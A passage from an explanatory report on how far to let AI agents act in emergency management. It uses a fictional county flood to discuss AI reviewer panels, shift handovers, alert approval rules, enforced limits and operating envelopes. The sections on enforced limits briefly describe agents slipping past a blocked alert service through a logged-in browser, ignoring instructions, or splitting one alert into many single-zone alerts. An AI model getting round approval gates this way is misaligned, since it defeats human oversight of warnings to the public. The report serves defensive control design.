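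The county can reduce this risk by giving members different things to read. One could read the raw gauge records, another the reports from past floods and a third the agent's summary, each voting before hearing from the others. Members could also write down the options they expect to see before the shortlist arrives, so that they notice if an evacuation plan is missing. A human secretary who prepares the papers has the same power as an agent, and the same precautions apply. In Chiang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, every group member saw the same profile, so it provides no evidence on whether dividing up the material works. Dividing it would also leave each member knowing less about the whole case.

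### Panels of AI reviewers

An organisation might form a committee of several AI reviewers that vote on each proposal. If five reviewers were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time. But reviewers that run on the same model, or on models trained on much the same text, may make the same mistakes.

A simple model of five reviewers shows how much correlated errors matter. In a share *c* of cases, all five give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each reviewer's accuracy is therefore 80% whatever the value of *c*, and *c* equals the correlation between any two reviewers' errors.

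| Correlation (*c*) | Majority right | Right when all five agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

Above a correlation of about 0.74, the panel does worse than five independent people who are each right only 70% of the time. The last column is more worrying because people tend to treat unanimity as near-certainty. With a correlation of 0.5, a unanimous panel is wrong about 15% of the time, but an official who assumed independence would expect it to be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

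Before counting the reviewers' votes, the county should use old cases with known answers to estimate the correlation between their errors. If two reviewers are each wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, they would both be wrong in about 40 if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong in 120, the correlation is 0.5. Giving the same model five different job titles, such as "hydrologist" and "safety inspector", may produce five different explanations without changing the correlation.

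### Dissenters and named deciders

Committees have long used a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* that this can improve discussion, but that people playing the role argue less persuasively than people who believe what they are saying, and they may worry about whether the group will accept them. The researchers therefore gave the role to GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old.

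The 350 participants, in 120 groups, made the same kind of prediction about defendants. Each member first made a private prediction. The group then saw a different AI model's advice and discussed the case, and the majority of the members' final predictions became the group's decision. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a devil's advocate argued against either the AI's advice or the majority's initial view, and either asked three critical questions at the start or took part throughout.

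Only the version that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations on a measure adjusted for case difficulty (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). The effect is small, and with four versions tested, one result so close to zero could easily be chance. No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong advice. The improvement also did not appear reliably where it was most needed, in cases involving Black defendants with few earlier crimes. The researchers had trained the AI without data on such defendants, and it was right about them only 37.5% of the time. The devil's advocate had access to the AI's predictions but not to information about this gap in its training.

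Groups with the most effective devil's advocate also talked longest, rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. A chair who judged the procedure by how the meeting felt might therefore drop the version that worked best. For the county, a dissenter who knows the agent's weaknesses, such as a planner who has kept a list of its past errors, seems better than a general-purpose critic. A software critic should run on a different model from the agent's, or it may miss what the agent misses.

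This experiment can't show whether private votes help, because every group voted privately. The case for voting first comes from the arithmetic and from experiments with individuals, in which committing to an answer reduces overreliance but can also make people reject good advice. A committee partly avoids this drawback if it uses the advice only to settle narrow votes, since the advice can then affect the decision without members changing their minds.

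Naming one person as the decider is meant to solve a different problem, which is that nobody in particular answers for a vote. Mosier and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that naming someone will by itself make him check more carefully. Giving him the final say could also lose the benefit of the other four judgements. The county could instead name the chair to answer for the procedure. He would confirm that the votes came before the advice, and would sign a written reason whenever the committee departed from a 4–1 or unanimous private vote. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, but it would take little effort and leave a record that someone can check.

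Pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study sometimes remembered seeing confirming signals that had never been there, so minutes written after a discussion may list evidence that nobody used. Each member should therefore write a sentence of reasons on the ballot, naming the evidence behind the vote. If all five members cite the agent's forecast, their votes rest on a single source, and the chair should send for the gauge records before the committee adopts the rule.

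## AI in emergency operations centres

On the night of a flood, the county's emergency operations centre must apply the rules that the flood committee adopted in the spring. It has more people than the lone duty officer does, but far less time than the committee had. Its staff change every few hours, and the person with the legal power to order an evacuation may be asleep at home.

### How a centre works

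Many centres stand idle until an official activates them. *Presidio of Monterey conducts full-scale emergency response exercise* (Leggett, 2026) describes an April 2026 exercise at this US Army base in California, which simulated a wildfire in a housing area. The base's fire crews set up incident command and then shared it with the Monterey Fire Department. Meanwhile, the base's leaders activated the operations centre to coordinate resources, communication and decisions. Incident command directs the crews at the scene, while the centre supports them and handles tasks that they can't, such as shelters and messages to the public.

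Staff leave their usual jobs and take on defined roles. In Healthbeat's *How AI can help strengthen emergency response to public health threats*, Jay Varma, a physician who has managed emergency responses in several countries, lists these roles as leadership, planning, logistics, operations and communications. In the flood county, operations closes roads and sends rescue boats, logistics finds buses, planning works out what the next shift will need, and communications writes the public messages. Real agencies often have too few people to fill these roles. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that more than half of local agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff.

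People in different roles stay informed through situation reports, which describe what has happened, what crews are doing about it and what they still need. Varma writes that in a large emergency the managers may meet as often as every eight hours, and that the arriving shift learns from the notes what the departing shift decided. These documents often become the official record, which matters if someone sues.

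Who can order an evacuation varies from place to place. Texas law, for example, gives this power to mayors and county judges (the elected heads of county governments). Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* that large or highly visible emergencies often move decisions from experts to elected officials, sometimes because only the officials have the legal power to make them. These officials may have no training in the hazard.

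Suppose in the flood county only the emergency director can order people to leave, while the duty officer can send an alert that advises them to. If the county lets its agent send advisory alerts, the agent must not be able to write "You must leave now", because that is an order, which only the director can give. A limit on the agent's authority therefore has to cover the wording of its messages as well as its permission to send them.

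### What centres use and what researchers propose

Staff in emergency operations centres can use AI to summarise reports, forecast the hazard, allocate people and supplies, or draft and send alerts. Evidence of real use is strongest for summaries and weakest for sending alerts.

Greenberg and Anderson asked officials from 14 US states, counties, cities and towns about their work. The officials most often complained that they had to piece together a picture of the emergency from too many sources, often by hand. Few used sophisticated AI, but many described using language models to take notes, combine information, translate or help plan the response. Some used a model their organisation had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts and said they entered only public information.

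An organisation can't set a level of autonomy for an AI system that its staff use unofficially and without its knowledge. If a planner pastes twenty field reports into her personal AI account and copies the answer into the situation report, her colleagues may assume it is based on her own reading of all twenty. The county could require her to mark the paragraph as machine-written. A ban would probably be harder to enforce and might make staff less willing to admit using AI.

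Some systems gather information before anyone asks for it. The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources initiative uses machine learning to collect and analyse public information about health threats in real time, according to *Building the future of public health intelligence*. Balajee, Pasi and colleagues (2017) write in *Sustainable Model for Public Health Emergency Operations Centers for Global Settings* that a health agency should also verify and investigate the information it receives.

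The clearest example of AI in forecasting and allocation comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers working with Virginia's health department built dashboards from data on people's movements and vaccinations. The dashboards helped officials plan reopening and place vaccination sites. *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026) adds that the team's estimates of vaccine uptake from internet searches were one to two weeks ahead of official federal reports, but it doesn't report whether the dashboards led to better decisions. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study based on workshops with American emergency managers, describes AI that helped plan evacuation routes, improve hazard forecasts and spread information faster, though most of the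 managers remained cautious.

Allocation is harder to judge than forecasting because it may never become clear who should have come first. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, describes two methods of ranking districts in Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Both methods used the same data, but many of the districts ranked most vulnerable by one were among the least vulnerable according to the other. If the county's agent ranks neighbourhoods for buses, the method may determine who waits, so the council should choose it before the flood.

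There is much less evidence on elected officials. Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues (2026), in *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making*, searched for studies published from 2014 to 2024. Of 13,239 records, seven met their criteria, all concerning COVID-19. Three described AI analysing information but gave little detail on how the analysis affected policy. Two reported a more direct link between AI and government action, and the other two were intermediate.

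The review found that even researchers who set out to describe AI in a crisis decision often couldn't trace what it had contributed. Its seven studies can't show how often officials use AI, because a mayor who consults a language model in private leaves nothing for researchers to find, and the search ended before the newest systems appeared.

*LLMs in the Real World* (2026) examines a language-model tool already in use at a US emergency call centre. The researchers studied the tool's marketing and met staff involved in its deployment. They conclude that misconceptions about language technology, combined with gaps in accountability, can lead to risky deployments, which is a warning for emergency operations centres procuring similar tools. Call takers handle one caller at a time, however, so the case is weak evidence of how AI would affect an operations centre coordinating a flood response.

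*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sketches a mobile command post in which separate AI agents sort incoming reports by severity, assign vehicles, assess conditions in the field and communicate with neighbouring agencies, with human approval. Varma suggests that AI could take minutes and draft situation reports. For *Artificial intelligence-enabled early warning systems for public health preparedness* (2026), Addison, Pooransingh and De Freitas surveyed six of Trinidad and Tobago's nine county medical officers. All six wanted AI warning systems to cover floods. Five thought automated alerts would be useful, and five thought it important that experts review AI-generated alerts. The survey didn't cover how they would manage a review when an alert couldn't wait.

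Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues propose a lifecycle of six phases for AI in public health emergencies:

1. Define the decision, the people who will use the output and the consequences of being wrong.
2. Build the model and validate it, including for different groups and regions.
3. Fit it into the existing workflow and test it there.
4. Use it in the emergency, with officials keeping the final authority.
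5. Compare its predictions with what happens, and adjust it.
6. Review its usefulness afterwards.

The order of the lifecycle's phases is sensible, particularly because the first phase requires an agency to name a decision before it looks for software. But nobody has yet tested the lifecycle as a whole, and its rule that AI must never decide autonomously makes no exception for emergencies that develop too fast for a person to decide. Leggett's account of the Monterey exercise doesn't mention AI.

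### Summaries that pass from shift to shift

Delegating situation reports to an AI system can be riskier than it looks. A report has no effect until somebody acts on it, but people in a busy centre act on it constantly, and the arriving shift may have little other information.

Suppose the agent writes each report from the previous report and the latest messages, and an important fact has a 95% chance of being kept each time. Three days of eight-hour shifts have eight handovers, so a fact from the first shift has a 0.95⁸ chance, or about 66%, of reaching the last one. If the agent writes each report from the full log instead, the chance stays at 95%.

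Repeated summarising can also change facts. A caller's report that the old levee might be seeping becomes "seepage reported at levee", and two shifts later "levee leaking". People who write summaries do this too, but an arriving planner can ask a departing colleague what she meant.

Varma says a skilled person must always check AI-written text before anyone distributes it, and notes that editing is faster than writing. An editor can catch a false sentence by looking it up, but she can't notice a missing report unless she reads the originals, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her. The county could have the agent link every sentence to its source and keep a separate list of open problems that only a person can close. The seeping levee would then stay on the list until someone had gone to look at it.

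Handovers also affect who can stop the agent. Ige and Fakuade (2026), in *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health*, ask agencies to settle who makes the final decision to override, pause or discontinue an AI system. In a centre, that authority has to belong to a role, such as planning chief, because any named person will eventually go off shift. At handover, staff should state who holds the role now and whether anyone has overridden the agent since the last shift. Otherwise, the new planning chief may unknowingly switch a faulty forecast back on.

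### Many people relying on one system

SAPEA points out that the classic levels of automation assume one operator in a stable setting, whereas a crisis involves many people and many machines. Giving more tasks to AI can make the whole group perform worse if people lose track of the situation or stop coordinating.

Suppose the agent proposes sending the county's only ten buses to a care home, and the logistics chief approves. Four minutes later, it proposes sending the same ten to a flooded school, and her deputy approves. Each proposal is reasonable on its own, but the county can't carry out both. The agent is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale both times, and the scale doesn't capture the conflict. The county needs one list of commitments that updates with every approval and shows whoever is approving what effect their approval will have.

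Shared software can also make one mistake look like several confirmations. If the agent misreads a message and marks the north bridge as closed, logistics sends the buses another way, communications tells residents to avoid the bridge and operations moves its crew. The director then hears from three sections that the bridge is closed. All three reports rest on the agent's one misreading, and the director may have only a minute to find that out. Operations could keep a radio link to the crew at the bridge and report what the crew sees before looking at the shared map.

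### Two ways to get an alert wrong

Three recent failures show what can go wrong when a government warns the public. They involved people, procedures and ordinary alerting software, so they aren't evidence about AI, but an AI system that drafts or sends alerts would have to work within similar arrangements.

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones across the state warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. A Federal Communications Commission investigation found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change and that an officer mistook it for a real attack. The software prompted him to confirm the alert, and he did. Colleagues who heard the same drill message understood it was an exercise, so requiring a second person's approval might well have stopped the alert. The agency had not prepared a correction and took 38 minutes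 to send one to phones.

Los Angeles County made a different mistake on January 9, 2025, during a week of severe wildfires. It meant to send an evacuation warning to people near one fire, but the message reached phones across the county of about ten million people. According to a report by Representative Robert Garcia, staff had marked the correct area, but the software sent the alert without it, probably because of a network problem. A careful reviewer could have approved the correct draft and still missed the error. To catch it, she would have needed to see what the system was about to transmit, such as the number of phones it would reach.

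In Kerr County, Texas, the failure was a delayed alert. At 4:22 a.m. on July 4, 2025, as the Guadalupe River rose, a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send a local alert telling residents to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents received the county's alert only hours later. More than 100 people died in the county's floods. The National Weather Service had already sent its own warnings, so nobody can say how many of those people an earlier local alert would have saved.

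Hawaii needed another check before sending an alert, while Kerr County needed one fewer, or at least a supervisor who could answer at once. A county that reacts only to its own last failure may make the opposite failure more likely. It can do better by setting different approval rules for different kinds of message. For example, an alert to the whole county could require two people, an alert to one riverside zone could require only the duty officer, and anyone on duty could send a prewritten correction.

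The source of the delay also determines whether AI would help. If water will reach a zone in 60 minutes and families need 40 minutes to leave, the alert must go out within 20 minutes.

| Arrangement | Writing the alert | Reaching the director | Deciding | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff write it, director approves | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Agent writes it, director approves | Almost none | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
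| Staff write it, duty officer approves | 5 minutes | None | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

With these invented times, the agent saves five minutes, but the alert is still late. Letting the duty officer approve the alert gets it out in time without any AI. The county should time each step before it buys a system that speeds up only one.

### When nobody has time to approve

Earthquake warnings must go out too quickly for a duty officer to review them. An earthquake sends out fast waves that do little damage, followed by slower ones that shake buildings harder. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves, and a computer estimates the earthquake's strength and sends a warning before the slower waves arrive.

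An earthquake's slow waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a town 70 kilometres away after about 20 seconds. If the sensors and computers take six seconds to produce an alert, the town gets 14 seconds of warning. An officer who took 15 seconds to read the message and click "approve" would release it after the shaking had begun. Systems such as ShakeAlert on the US West Coast therefore send alerts automatically.

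People decide in advance how strong the estimated earthquake and shaking must be to trigger these alerts, who receives them and what they tell people to do. A false alarm also does little harm, since most people only crouch under a table for a minute. An evacuation sends families onto wet roads at night, so the earthquake example doesn't justify automatic evacuation alerts when the county has an hour to consult someone first.

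### Triggers agreed in advance

Aid organisations use a similar arrangement for slower disasters. In forecast-based financing, an organisation and its funders agree on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a sum of money. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the fund releases the money without a new appeal. Staff can then deliver clean water supplies before a flood, for example, instead of waiting to raise money with photographs of the damage. SAPEA lists forecast-based financing among the uses for AI forecasts.

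People may still carry out an "automatic" response here, for example by driving the trucks. But they no longer reconsider whether to act at the moment when they are tired and most afraid of being wrong.

The flood committee could set a trigger for its riverside zone by checking past forecasts against what the river did. The table uses an invented 40-year record with eight floods.

| Forecast that triggers an alert | Alerts in 40 years | False alerts | Floods without an alert |
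| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 metres | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 metres | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 4.5 metres | 5 | 0 | 3 |

At 3.5 metres, almost half the alerts would be false. This is still the best of the three thresholds on the costs the county used earlier, because raising it to 4 metres would avoid five false evacuations, which cost 20 units in total, but leave one more flood without a warning, which costs 90. A member who worries that residents will stop responding can use the record in March to argue for 4 metres. With only eight floods, however, one more could change the ranking.

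Staff can also use a trigger under pressure, because a rule such as "If the forecast reaches 3.5 metres, alert zone B" fits on a card. One official told Greenberg and Anderson that flipping through a 120-page plan during an incident was "not ideal".

It is harder to decide whether anyone may overrule the trigger. If any official can stop the alert, the frightened discussion the committee wanted to avoid may happen then. If nobody can, a broken gauge could cause the agent to evacuate the valley. The county could allow the duty officer to stop an alert only when a source outside the forecast contradicts it, such as an engineer standing at the river. Issuing an alert without the trigger should be much easier, so that an officer who sees water in the street doesn't have to wait for the forecast to confirm it.

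### A storm outside the model's experience

A trigger's reliability depends on the forecast it uses. SAPEA finds that AI forecasts work best for hazards that occur often and in similar conditions. They may miss unprecedented events, and they can be overconfident when conditions no longer resemble their training data. Forecasts of rare tropical cyclones have seen some progress, which SAPEA expects may extend to other extreme weather.

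Suppose a wildfire burns the hills above the county in August. Burned ground absorbs less water, so a November storm that would once have raised the river to 3.2 metres now raises it to 4.5. The model has data on rainfall and past river levels but none on the fire. It forecasts 3.2 metres, which is below the 3.5-metre trigger, so no alert goes out.

The rainfall in this storm is ordinary, and the unusual fact, the burned ground, isn't among the agent's inputs. A safeguard that has the agent ask for help when its inputs fall outside the range it has seen before would therefore miss this storm, though it would catch record rainfall.

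The committee's 40-year record wouldn't reveal the weakness either. Say the trigger catches 95% of familiar floods but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, and one serious flood in ten is unfamiliar. It will then catch

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%.

If the record contains only familiar floods, the trigger will appear to catch 95% of floods. Nearly two-thirds of the floods it misses will be unfamiliar ones, for which the county is probably also least prepared.

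Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues give an invented example of this kind of failure. A state uses AI to forecast demand for hospital beds two to four weeks ahead. A more severe strain of influenza appears, the model underestimates demand, and experts notice within 48 hours and correct the forecast by hand. Two days is quick enough when the forecast looks weeks ahead, but the county's flood would be over by then. Because the example is invented, it illustrates good oversight but doesn't show that real experts would notice in time.

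For the flood, a second trigger could use the river level. If the upstream gauge rises half a metre above the forecast for that hour, the centre calls the duty officer, and if it rises a metre above, the alert goes out. This might give residents 90 minutes of warning instead of six hours, but it works whatever the cause of the forecast error, including a fire, a blocked culvert or an unreported dam release. SAPEA also recommends combining AI forecasts with traditional models, which are often better at extrapolating to conditions unlike the past. That would help only if the traditional model took the fire into account.

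The committee should also write down that an alert can start an evacuation but the absence of one never rules it out. After a few quiet years, an officer may start to assume that no alert means no danger, and a rule meant to speed up evacuation would then delay it. After a major change such as the fire, the committee should meet again and lower the threshold until the model has operated through a few storms on the burned ground.

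### One reviewer, a committee or a centre

The right permissions for an agent can depend on who receives its output. In the last row, A2 to A4 are the permission levels from Zheng and colleagues.

| | One reviewer | Committee | Operations centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Minutes for each request | Weeks | Hours at first, then minutes |
| Independence of judgement | Depends on whether she forms a view before reading the draft | High if members vote before they see the advice | Low if every section works from the same map |
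| Information | The screen, and whoever she can telephone | Full records, but nothing about tonight | The latest reports, often incomplete or contradictory |
| Authority | What the county has delegated to her | Can adopt rules but doesn't direct crews | Divided among roles, and the power to order an evacuation may lie outside the room |
| Chance to undo | Little, once she has approved an alert | Good, until someone applies the rule | Can redirect crews and send corrections, but can't recall an alert |
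| Permitted level | A3, with an approval gate and few enough requests for her to check. Otherwise A2 | A2: the agent advises, and members decide | A3 for logs and other work that staff can reverse. Approval for alerts while there is time, and A4 only for alerts under an agreed trigger |

The centre has the best reason to let the agent act, but only on actions that the committee has already examined. The committee has the least reason, because it loses almost nothing by waiting another day. For example, the centre could let the agent send an alert when the forecast passes 3.5 metres, a threshold that people set in March. It should not let the agent pick its own threshold during the storm, because that would be a new decision and no one in the centre would have time to check it.

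The county also has to decide which column applies at a given moment. One duty officer may be the only person working at two in the morning, before anyone has activated the centre. If the agent's permissions assume that a planning chief is watching the forecast and a logistics chief is watching the buses, those permissions should take effect only when both chiefs have signed in, and lapse when either leaves without a replacement.

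## Limits that hold a system to its permitted level

The county wants some of its agent's permissions to lapse when the planning chief or the logistics chief leaves the operations centre. If that rule exists only in the agent's instructions, it depends on the agent to detect that someone has left, remember the rule and follow it. Having the county's other systems check who is signed in before they accept a request from the agent would remove that dependence.

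### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is text that the agent reads, such as "Never send an alert without approval". An enforced limit works outside the agent and blocks a prohibited action even if the agent tries it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, recommends enforced limits, especially for higher-risk actions. Different users tend to write different instructions, and an agent may bypass or "forget" them.

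*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to act as a research analyst. With the right tools, the agent may still be able to prepare a share order and ask a broker to carry it out. The instruction influences what the agent tries to do, but only a check between the agent and the broker can stop the order.

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever appears to break a rule. It works outside the agent, but it can misjudge what it checks. If a guardrail catches 99% of forbidden alerts and a faulty agent drafts 200 of them, about two get through. An alert service that requires the duty officer's code would stop all 200, as long as the agent can't obtain a code. Cuneo and colleagues therefore recommend that, where feasible, organisations enforce important prohibitions independently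 of how the agent interprets them.

An enforced limit blocks only the route it applies to. Some agents can use a computer and browser as a person would. If the county blocks its agent's direct connection to the alert service but lets it use a browser in which the duty officer is logged in, the agent can still open the service's web page and click "send".

It is also risky to assume that a product comes with limits. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps, launched with limited security controls and permissive default settings. IMDA advises organisations to tighten those settings, use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, and keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data.

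Instructions remain useful for anything that nobody can write as a fixed rule, such as keeping a message calm. Only the emergency director may order people to leave, and the county could enforce that limit by having the alert service accept only prewritten advisory messages from the agent, with blanks for the zone and the shelter. The agent then couldn't write "You must leave now", but it also couldn't warn residents about a fallen power line unless someone had prepared a message for that.

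### What an operating envelope contains

An operating envelope is the set of actions, data, tools, amounts, places and times within which a system may act. Cuneo and colleagues include in the envelope permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, and the accounts, data, tools and outside parties the agent may deal with. They also include how long the permission lasts, when the agent must turn to a person, when it loses its authority, and limits on its operations and resources.

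The table applies these items to the county's agent on the night of a flood. The limits are invented, and the last column shows what enforces each rule.

| Item | Rule | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted actions | Read gauges, forecast flooding, draft reports, reserve buses, and send advisory alerts | The agent's account has no other functions |
| Forbidden actions | Ordering an evacuation, or changing a threshold or its own permissions | The alert service accepts only advisory messages, and the agent can't log in to the settings |
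| Data | Gauge records, maps and tonight's reports. Household numbers, but no names, addresses or health needs | The database returns only these fields |
| Tools and contacts | The forecast model, the alert and bus services, and email to the dam operator and two neighbouring counties | The mail server rejects all other addresses |
| Value and rate limits | Alerts to three zones in any six hours, ten buses in total, and $500 of computing a night | Each service keeps its own count and stops at the limit |
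| Approval gates | The duty officer approves each alert, unless the forecast has reached the committee's 3.5-metre trigger. Going beyond three zones takes two people | The alert service checks the forecast and the approval codes |
| Duration | One eight-hour shift. Permission to reserve buses ends early if either chief signs out | The agent's passwords expire, and the bus service checks who has signed in |
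| Escalation | Someone calls the duty officer if a gauge stops reporting or an alert has waited five minutes, and calls the director after ten | A separate monitor places the calls |
| Revocation | The duty officer or planning chief can cut the agent off at any time | One switch cancels all its passwords |

An approval gate needs to check that the action is the one a person approved. Suppose the officer approves an alert for zones A and B, and the agent then adds zone C because the forecast has changed. If the alert service checks only whether an approval exists, it will send an alert that nobody approved. In the fictional bank that Cuneo and colleagues describe, a customer's approval covers one account, payee, amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new approval. The county could make each code valid only for the exact zones and wording that the officer saw.

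Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If the alert service sends a message but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may send the message again. Cuneo and colleagues would have the bank's system check what happened to a payment before retrying it. They also distinguish an agent's account of an action from the record kept by the system that performed it, so the county should use the alert service's log to determine what residents received.

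It is harder to decide what should happen when an enforcement mechanism itself fails. IMDA suggests refusing an action by default if, for example, nobody can reach the human supervisor. But refusing to send a flood alert could leave residents asleep as the water rises. The county should still require the agent to pass the check, but it should also give staff a way to send a prewritten alert by hand that doesn't depend on the agent or its approval system, and keep the siren wired to the river float.

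One of IMDA's published company examples has a nearly complete set of enforced limits. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rates for government contributions, the rules for expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't permit. The agent sees only reference numbers in place of salaries and bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

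This envelope limits the total transfer to the total base salary plus a margin, so it can miss an overpayment to one employee. If salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, an agent could overpay one person by $25,000 without exceeding the maximum. A limit on each employee's pay would prevent that, but someone would have to update it for every bonus. Terminal 3's account gives no error rates, so it shows that a company has built such a system but not how well the system works.

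### From an assessment to a level

An envelope takes several lines to describe, but managers often want a single number. Cuneo and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0, an agent only finds and summarises information. At level 1 it recommends actions, and at level 2 it acts once a person has approved each consequential action. At level 3 it may carry out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval, and at level 4 it coordinates broader tasks under supervision.

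The number is only a summary. The envelope sets what the agent may do, and each action keeps its own conditions, so the county's agent would be at level 3 for alerts that the trigger sets off and level 2 for all others. This avoids much of the trouble with giving a whole system one score. Like the rest of the method, the envelope and the scale are still untested proposals.

IMDA starts a step earlier, by asking whether to use an agent at all. An organisation first considers how much harm a mistake could do. This depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether people can reverse those changes. It then considers how likely a mistake is. Mistakes become more likely with complex tasks, more freedom to choose the steps, exposure to untrusted content, and several agents working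 together. They may also be more likely with a supplier's agent whose workings the buyer can't see.

The organisation then limits the tools and data the agent can reach, its freedom to depart from a written procedure, and how far a malfunction could spread. Finally, it decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. Under this approach, the county might conclude that a fixed program should read the gauges and that only drafting reports needs an agent.

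Dayos, an automation company, assessed its internal IT requests before an agent took them over. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether people could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Resolve the request once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
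| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The assessment is easy to follow, and it kept the agent from handling a tenth of the requests. But Dayos counts everything in the top row, including requests for access, as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds but can't make someone forget a confidential file he has already read. The company audits a sample of these cases biweekly, which may be too late to prevent that harm. Splitting access requests by what they open would be safer, so that requests for a shared calendar stay in the top row and requests for salary files move down.

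The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels and requires more review at each higher level. It is building a system to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that system is in place. By default, MSD also confines agents built into suppliers' software to that software, because suppliers may not have tested what their agents do when they access other systems.

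Companies have used parts of Singapore's approach, and IMDA revised its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The case studies don't compare results with and without the limits, so they are better evidence that the practices are workable than that they prevent harm. The framework is also non-binding, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, so a company can adopt the levels without enforcing them.

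### Limits that change with conditions

An envelope rests on evidence that the system works, and that evidence comes from particular conditions. Shajari proposes a way to adjust an agent's permissions when those conditions change:

1. A person or organisation sets a ceiling that the agent's permissions can never exceed.
2. The control system keeps the evidence for the agent's reliability, along with the conditions under which the evidence holds.
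3. When something relevant changes, the control system checks whether the evidence still applies.
4. A policy determines what the agent may do on the evidence that remains.
5. If the agent's permissions change, so does their version number, and the control system rejects any approval with an old number.

The proposal separates whether an agent may take part in a type of action from how independently it may do so. An agent might lose the authority to place orders by itself but still be allowed to propose them. Or it might continue to place orders by itself, but with a lower limit on the value of each one.

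Shajari tested this in a prototype built on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In a normal market, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered a state that the evidence didn't cover, the agent could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, which needed a person's approval. The agent stayed the same throughout, and it regained its earlier permissions when the market returned to normal.

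In another test, two policies received the same evidence about the same change. The cautious policy reduced the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The evidence alone therefore doesn't determine how much autonomy an agent should have, and someone must also decide how much risk to accept and write that decision into the policy.

Distinguishing accurate evidence from evidence that still applies would help the county after the wildfire in the hills. Its 40-year flood record is still accurate, but it describes hills that absorbed more rain than they do now. If the committee had listed "no recent fire upstream" as a condition of the trigger, a report of the fire would have prompted a review before the November storm. Without that condition, the control system would have done nothing. Shajari acknowledges that the method can't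 reliably find dependencies that people left out.

Reducing an agent's authority also isn't always safer. A trading agent that stops trading may miss a profit, but a flood agent that can no longer send alerts may leave a zone without a warning. After the fire, the committee's lower trigger is therefore a better response than suspending the agent's alerts.

Version numbers deal with approvals that have gone out of date. Suppose the officer approves an alert at 11:00 p.m. and the message waits in a queue. At 11:05 the planning chief finds a faulty gauge and suspends the agent's permission to send alerts. The approval still carries the old version number, so the alert service rejects it. In the prototype, the control system rejected an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker, but the test didn't cover orders that an outside company had already accepted. Likewise, a later change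 can't stop an alert once the county has handed it to the phone networks, so the check belongs at the last point the county controls.

These tests, run in one field and with no real money, show that the software followed the rules its author gave it, but not that those rules would have prevented losses. The calculations are fast, averaging under four millionths of a second for each change of permissions, though Shajari measured this with a configuration other than the trading one and left out networks and databases. Writing down the conditions behind each permission and keeping them up to date would probably take an organisation far more effort.

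### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the valley has twelve zones. County policy requires two people to approve a valley-wide alert but only one to approve an alert to a single zone. An agent that sends a separate alert to each of the twelve zones reaches everyone with only one person approving each alert. It may do this because it responds to each zone's forecast as it arrives, without trying to evade the rule.

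The envelope prevents this by counting zones instead of messages over six hours. But a real flood in five zones will also reach the limit, and residents of the fourth and fifth must wait for another approver. If finding one at night takes eight minutes, the county should account for that delay when it sets the limit, or keep a second approver on call.

If the county's agent could both read the full list of residents who need help leaving, including their illnesses, and email neighbouring counties, the county would also risk the kind of data leak that Kaptein and colleagues describe. The county could address this risk in at least three ways.

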